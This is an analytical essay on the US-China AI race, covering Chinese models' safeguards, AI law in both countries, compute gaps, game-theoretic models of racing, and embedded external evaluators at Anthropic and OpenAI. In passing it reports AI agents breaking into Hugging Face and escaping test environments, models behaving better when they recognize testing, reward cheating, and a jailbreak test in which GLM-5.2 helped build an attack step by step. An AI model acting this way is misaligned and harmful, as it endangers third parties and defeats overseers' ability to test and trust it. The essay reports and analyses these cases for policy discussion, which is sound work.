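The most detailed public test of a Chinese model's safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step with no stated bad intent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

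CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its service, but tested the American models with their filters on. This comparison is fair for people who download the model but may be unfair to Z.ai's own service. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did no better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

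CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American business and administers the controls on chip exports, so it is not a neutral body. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it wrote in its summary that they lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption", although adoption is not a measure of safety. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* connects that evaluation with a government plan to secure American leadership. But CAISI also publishes results that don't suit its department. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's newest model cost less than a comparable American one on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Its measurements therefore deserve more trust than its choice of what to emphasize.

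Chinese developers are showing signs of improvement on safety. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and said it would reserve the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered new limits on Kimi's help with cyberattacks, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating to earn rewards.

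Concordia has reasons to be generous to Chinese institutions, including the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, because it works with them and would lose influence if they stopped talking to it. But it also reports bad news. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes Concordia's monitoring platform as tracking 15 developers worldwide. In the spring of 2026, Concordia used the platform and found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

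On the public evidence, the big Chinese developers do less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to test for dangerous abilities and restrict them. But an American company and a French one received the same failing grade as DeepSeek in the institute's index, so nationality doesn't explain much of the difference. Releasing a model's weights matters more than nationality, because it lets other people remove even good safeguards.

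### What Chinese law requires

China has more binding national law on AI than the United States. Companies have had to register recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator since 2022. Since August 2023, they have also had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. No American federal law requires a comparable check before release. China has also required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

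These rules mostly govern what a model may say. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and a company seeking approval must show that its model refuses politically forbidden questions. A model can pass and still help with a cyberattack. The 2023 rules also exempt systems not offered to the public, so they would not have covered an internal research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

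The newer measures are more relevant to catastrophic risk but less binding. China recently added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the article created no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards are still only planned, but they would presumably cover training and internal use.

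Official Chinese views on loss of control seem to have changed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought the problem unlikely to arise soon. By September 2026, according to Concordia AI, China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control as a risk. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

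Publishing an essay commits China's leadership to much less than passing a law would. China also has a strategic reason to urge caution while it is behind, since a limit on capability would stop the Americans first. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, and the leadership has little reason to frighten its own officials with a danger it doesn't believe in. The essay is therefore fairly good evidence that some people near the top are worried, but poor evidence of what they would give up to reduce the danger.

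### What the Chinese state does with AI

The evidence on repression is strong and concerns events that have already happened. In Xinjiang, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flag people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's police app in 2019 and found that it treated using too much electricity or avoiding one's neighbors as suspicious. By many outside estimates, the authorities detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims around that time.

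None of this needed a frontier model, but a better model could make repression worse. A state that records everyone's messages needs somebody to read them, and models are much cheaper than police officers. Fear of losing control of AI wouldn't restrain such a government either, because a system that perfectly obeyed the state would address the concern in *Qiushi* and still put dissidents in greater danger.

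China's armed forces also want AI. A 2019 defense white paper said war was evolving toward "intelligentized" forms. American officials allege that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. It said the model had carried out most of the operation. American companies' lead in AI had not stopped the group from using one of their models. Anthropic benefits politically from such warnings, but this one also reflected badly on its product.

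The claim about conquest is more speculative. China claims Taiwan and has refused to rule out taking it by force, so a military advantage from AI would make a war there more likely. Plans for domination beyond Taiwan are much harder to document. People who expect wider domination mostly infer it from what powerful states tend to do with large advantages, which should make them worry about the United States too.

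### How close is China?

China is far behind the United States in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of China's largest AI data centers, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines estimates of Huawei's chip sales with the site's power capacity, which Cottier and Bye inferred from cooling units visible in satellite photographs. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

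Two sites are a limited basis for comparing countries, but chip production supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

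China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, think this could help it narrow the gap. But spare power is of limited use without good chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centers of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, but notes that published estimates of the Chinese figure differ by a factor of 15.

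The models are much closer than the computing power would suggest. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier that spring. CAISI scored the models' ability with a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

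DeepSeek reported that its model performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests were private. On a well-known public programming test, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent and an American one scored 81, but on a private test they scored 44 and 78.

GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind when it came out in June. In late November, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) estimated in *AI* that the American lead was nine months, up from between three and six. These estimates use different methods, so they don't establish a trend.

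### Chips and copied answers

According to Parekh, Chinese developers stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models. In November the US government and American developers moved against all three.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping chip controls. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and push China to build its own industry. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling the chips, as Anthropic does in keeping them from its Chinese competitors. CFR and Huang could both be right, because controls can slow China for several years and leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards.

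Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000, which seems too few to explain much of its progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so much weaker than US models at hacking. A distilled model might copy the kinds of answers it sees often and miss abilities that rarely show up in them. Nobody outside these companies can say how much distillation has narrowed the gap with US models.

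### The same questions about the United States

President Trump dismisses talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax and has shown little interest in new rules. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). A week later he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

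An executive order in June began to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". No single American agency is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release. China's agencies are also divided. The binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from states such as California, and several companies want Congress to override them.

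The federal government can act forcefully against an AI company. It ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and it punished the company for refusing to allow two military uses of Claude. Neither action was based on a published safety standard that a developer could have checked in advance.

The United States military's demand for AI is large. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. The United States has also carried out mass surveillance. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting foreigners' data from Google, Microsoft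 and other American companies.

The biggest difference is that Americans can challenge their government. Anthropic sued the US government and won an injunction, and voters can replace a president. Chinese law requires organizations to assist the intelligence services, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek publicly refusing the army and then winning in court. When Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators in 2020, the authorities halted the record share offering of his other company, Ant Group, within two weeks.

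These protections do much less for people outside the United States, who can't vote there and have few rights against American surveillance. A critic in Beijing or Brussels can point out that the American companies sell to the Pentagon and that OpenAI put a former NSA director on its board. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers and lobbies for chip controls, and Amodei promises that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries pick a side. Such a critic may take a promise to build AI for all of humanity to mean that the United States will control it.

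Calling AI companies mere instruments of the state is too simple, because in the Pentagon dispute a company refused the government. But the critic's argument doesn't depend on companies cooperating. A government that can cut off a model overnight can use that power against foreign customers even if the developer objects.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments had opened a dialogue on AI by May 2026. Their leaders then discussed the subject twice in the autumn.

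| Meeting | What they reportedly agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 25 | To continue the dialogue, work on a channel for AI incidents, and say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Any binding commitment |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI, and human involvement in military decisions that use it | What the guardrails are, and how either side would check the other |

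Accounts of the September meeting differ. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) presents the channel as agreed, while Mills writes that the two sides agreed only to discuss a way to notify each other about incidents. He quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has adopted the new vocabulary and now calls the center CAISSI and writes "SI" in new documents.

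At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), which also reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting.

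Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the military agreement public a day later, when he described it on television (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned it, and neither government has explained how it would work. Involving humans could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches on a drone swarm that then operates on its own. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

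An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments would be worth having even if they agreed on nothing else. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would need to learn quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

### Danger is not an argument for speed

China's record in Xinjiang is evidence that its government would misuse powerful AI, but it does not show that faster American development would prevent this. The police there did not need the world's best model, and even with an American lead of eight months, they would have the abilities of today's best models eight months from now.

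The argument for racing is stronger when the danger is war, because then it matters who is ahead. A government that expects to lose is less likely to attack. But the lead has to be large enough to make a military difference, and racing may not enlarge it. Chinese developers learn from American publications and, to some extent, from American models' answers, so American progress speeds up Chinese progress. If both countries move twice as fast and China stays eight months behind, the United States has not extended its lead, and both countries reach dangerous abilities sooner.

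Racing can make loss of control more dangerous because it leaves less time to make systems safe, and an escaped system would threaten everyone, whichever country built it. Limits on chips and better protection against theft could preserve a lead without forcing the leader to rush. Amodei supports chip controls and a slower pace at home, so even someone convinced that China is dangerous doesn't have to conclude that American companies should go faster.

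## Does the prospect of a worse developer justify building?

Careless developers and repressive governments may well be dangerous, but that alone doesn't justify building powerful AI oneself. People who do so usually rely on a longer argument:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does.
2. A careful company at the front makes the outcome safer.
3. The careful company does not worsen the race, by joining it, more than it improves the outcome.

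The argument that a careful company should join the race to build powerful AI depends on three claims. The first is that others would build it anyway. If they wouldn't, the company would be creating the danger it wants to reduce. The second is that the company is safer than its rivals and can reach the front. If either part is false, its presence does no good. The third is that joining doesn't push the others to cut corners. If it does, the world could get a more careful leader and still be in more danger.

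In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly because they wanted to be more careful. Each new company's founders have believed they would be the careful exception, which could be true of one of them but not of all.

### A test with numbers

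Let p be the chance that the careful company displaces a careless one as the leader, and let s be the risk added by a faster race. Joining reduces the overall risk only if:

p × (risk under the careless leader − risk under the careful one) > s

Suppose p is 0.3, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent under the careless leader and 10 percent under the careful one. The gain from joining is then 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. If the faster race adds 2 points of risk, joining makes everyone safer. If it adds 4, joining makes everyone less safe, even though the company would carry half the risk of its rival as leader.

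The answer depends heavily on how bad the rival is. If the true risk under the careless leader is 15 percent, the gain falls to 1.5 points. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic has an incentive to get this wrong, because the more charitably it views its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there before quitting in the summer, did not notice the full extent of this bias until after leaving.

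The formula also leaves out the possibility that a careful company makes its rivals safer without displacing them, which is the point of Anthropic's race to the top. If its example cuts the risk under the careless leader from 20 percent to 18, and that leader stays ahead in 70 percent of cases, the overall risk falls by 1.4 points on top of the original 3. The formula omits, too, the useful work people could do instead of starting a frontier company, such as testing other companies' models or campaigning for a law. If that work would have reduced the risk by 1 point, starting the company has to reduce it by more than that to be the better choice.

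### Would somebody build it anyway?

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race started anyway. This is good evidence that one company's restraint achieves little once others are close behind. But *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) points out that Anthropic's founders were the team that had built GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. They thought that somebody else would build powerful AI, and their own earlier work had helped make that true.

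Fear of a catastrophe may not stop people convinced that the race is inevitable. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models competitors who would all suffer equally if any one of them caused a disaster. Each one compares going first with letting a rival go first. The harm from a disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. The competitors therefore decide based only on the prize for winning, and they all race.

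This result assumes that the race is already under way and that waiting would not make anyone safer. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and both sides can stably hold back if the expected harm from a misaligned system outweighs the advantage of being first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. So the claim that somebody will build powerful AI anyway is partly self-fulfilling, and the leading companies have more influence than anyone else in the industry over whether it comes true.

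### How a race affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

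A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win but gains less from winning. How far it cuts them depends partly on its "enmity" toward its rivals. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the highest possible ability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves each team's safety level. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't win, so it has less reason to be careful.

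The following chances of disaster come from the model's formulas, with enmity set to 1 and ability counting for up to twice as much as safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own ability, and ability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

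Knowledge of rivals' progress is dangerous because a leader then knows exactly how careful it can be without losing its lead. With an enmity of 1, a leader whose ability is 0.3 above the next team's chooses a safety level of 0.3. Halving enmity lowers the risk with five fully informed teams from 67 percent to 45 percent.

This finding complicates proposals that developers should reveal more about their progress. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's recent decision to publish its perplexity figures "a true olive branch", and Anthropic has since published its own. In the model, publishing such figures could make a close race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so disclosure may be worth the danger if it leads to an agreed limit.

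The model leaves out differences in values, which Anthropic's argument mainly depends on. Every team has the same preferences, and its caution depends only on its position in the race. The model therefore can't show whether a careful company would do better, but it shows why a company in a close race would be tempted to become less careful. Teams also choose only once, can't learn from one another's safety research, and face no laws. Newer work drops some of these simplifications. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, companies respond to their rivals' progress but see it only after a delay, because the most capable AI models stay private at first.

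*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast competing companies develop AI. In the model, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The figures for the racing companies are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful. If only one company slows down, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit of the common rule is lost. Adding companies also gives each one a stronger incentive to race, which counts against starting another.

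### Has the race to the top worked?

Even some of Anthropic's critics think it has influenced its rivals for the better. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but counts in its favor that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Zarkesh credits the company with setting important precedents on safety and transparency.

The clearest example is the safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's, though all three companies have since loosened them. But the British government was also asking companies for their safety policies in autumn 2023, before its AI summit, so rivals might have published something similar even if Anthropic had not.

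In 2026, OpenAI brought in outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack, before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. It also paused training twice before Anthropic delayed its next model. If these steps influenced Anthropic, they are evidence that companies copy each other's good practices and that the most safety-minded company doesn't have to be in the lead.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, giving Chinese developers models to distill, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

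It is hard to say how large the effect was. ChatGPT had already alarmed Google before the public could use Claude, and OpenAI would have competed with Google and Meta anyway. But a rival that takes customers and researchers every month gives a company more reason to hurry than one that only publishes papers.

An experiment gives some support to both sides. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or a step and a half unsafely. The unsafe move paid more immediately but increased the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. People were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, and more likely to switch to safe moves if their opponent played safely. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe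 play, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis.

The researchers made these findings in an exploratory analysis, after the predictions they had registered in advance failed. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, if companies behave at all like these players, a careful company sets a helpful example but does harm by moving fast.

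### A duty to change the circumstances

Soares demands that such a company "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*" without assuming that building is wrong. He doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you could do it more safely than your competitors, or whether getting paid billions changes the answer.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar dilemma. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought a utilitarian would obviously tell George to accept, and that this advice ignored how much it matters that George himself would be doing the work. George's choice is easier than Anthropic's in one respect, because he would slow the weapons work by taking the job, while a new frontier company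 may speed up AI development.

Soares's demand follows from the company's own excuse. If it builds dangerous systems only because others would, it should want to stop the others and be willing to make sacrifices to do so. Taken literally, "everything" is too much to demand, since a company that spent all its money on campaigning would soon have no influence. A more reasonable standard is that the company should give up part of its lead when that makes a shared limit more likely.

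Anthropic's record by this standard is mixed. It has called for binding limits and delayed its own training, but it circulated a draft law weaker than its public position. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of competitors and China have hampered cooperation. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85. He is especially scornful of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which would add up to only 12 weeks over six generations of models.

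Amodei argues that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He also says that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He relies mainly on influence. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says influence is "hugely more effective" at the frontier.

In the earlier example, Amodei is relying more on the 1.4 points from making rivals safer than on the 3 points from displacing them. That makes his argument more modest, but a faster race could more easily cancel out the benefit. CA23 doubts that influence is the real plan. It argues that Anthropic's actions suggest the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the research.

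Gan's model supports Amodei's claim that one company can't do much by stopping alone. It also supports Soares, because it suggests that nearly all the safety comes from a rule that binds everyone. If so, a company that stays in the race has a strong reason to make such a rule its priority.

### When the feared rival proves weaker

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared Hitler would get one first and thought only an Allied bomb could deter him from using it. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, that he was shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He stayed because, as he explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.

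Late that year, an American intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that this persuaded him to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because they feared Germany would build the bomb. According to Rotblat, the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no atomic weapons.

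The Manhattan Project lost its main reason for racing but carried on because the people in it had acquired other reasons. AI companies would face the same problem, and their staff also own shares, which gives them a financial reason to continue. The Manhattan Project also helped its next rival, the Soviet Union, which got the bomb's design from spies and tested a close copy in 1949.

The comparison has limits. The Allies had to guess what Germany was doing, while AI companies can try out each other's products. The AI companies' rivals are also real: the top American developers are a few months apart, and China is not very far behind. Rotblat's story does show that even sincere people may carry on after their original reason has gone, though it doesn't show that today's fears are mistaken. Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar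 situation.

### What would make a company stop?

Amodei's condition for stopping, a belief that nobody can build AI safely, is too narrow. A company could be right that safe AI is possible and still make a catastrophe more likely by taking part in the race. Evidence against any of the three claims should make the company reconsider.

| Claim | Evidence against it | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
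| Somebody will build powerful AI anyway | Rivals accept limits that outsiders can check, or fall far behind | Rivals have proposed limits, but none is binding |
| A careful company makes the outcome safer | Its models misbehave as badly as its rivals' do, or it overrides its own safety staff to keep up | Anthropic's break-ins were milder than OpenAI's but went unnoticed for months |
| Joining adds less risk than it removes | Rivals shorten their testing to match its releases | Outsiders can see release dates but rarely the reasons for them |

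Even if Anthropic should never have started developing advanced AI, it doesn't follow that it should stop now. It can't undo any acceleration it has already caused, and if it closed, its researchers and chips would probably go to its competitors. But this reasoning is convenient for Anthropic, which could use it every year to justify continuing, however badly things are going.

A company could also stop training more capable models without closing. It could keep selling the models it has and put its researchers to work on safety. Its revenue would fall as rivals improved, and Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that its revenue will grow. If Anthropic is serious about being willing to stop, it should avoid commitments that it could meet only by continuing to train more capable models.

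## Which outside checks make trust less necessary?

Anthropic itself would judge when it should stop, using evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. Outside checks could reduce how much the public has to take on faith, and older industries have tried several kinds.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, so in 1989 its trade association started a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not say by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for doing badly.

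*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program worked. Federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products.

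Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. There is therefore no sign that the program made its members better, though it probably did not make them worse. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that it would have made anyway.

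By 2002 the industry had tightened the program, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Nuclear power companies did better. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect its members' plants. INPO twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. In a study cited by King and Lenox, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

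Besides the threat of a shutdown, INPO had far fewer members to watch than Responsible Care did, and regulation limited competition among them, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs had little reason to fear losing its customers to a rival. Two industries are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most. AI also has only a few leading developers, but they compete fiercely, and no federal regulator enforces a published safety standard for their models. Outsiders also lack anything like the emissions data that exposed Responsible Care. For example, no law makes AI companies publish how often their agents break out of test environments.

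### How embedded evaluators work

Outside testers have usually examined a model just before its release. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its internal systems, and a model may behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested.

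Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can watch models during training, follow decisions about building and using them, and question employees directly, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. This lets them compare the company's promises with its conduct. An evaluator at OpenAI in June 2026 might have seen the alarm about agents communicating during a hacking test and asked why the test was still running.

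Outside reviewers need reliable methods as well as access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns that it is premature to talk of "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants, by contrast, can check a company's books against accepted rules. AI companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

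An evaluator's influence also depends on what it may publish and who can dismiss it. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said that both companies privately sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since someone who has seen one developer's training methods could carry them to another. But to explain a risk, an evaluator often needs the same details that a rival would most want.

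When no law requires access, evaluators also depend on the company to grant it. Days before Amodei made his promise, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic has largely done what Amodei said it would. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On October 15 it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff the kind of access its employees have. Six of them have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions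 without Anthropic's approval. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic used that power to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and describe what kind of evidence they covered, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, which is the problem Cotra had warned about in September.

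The Accenture partnership is a weaker check. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

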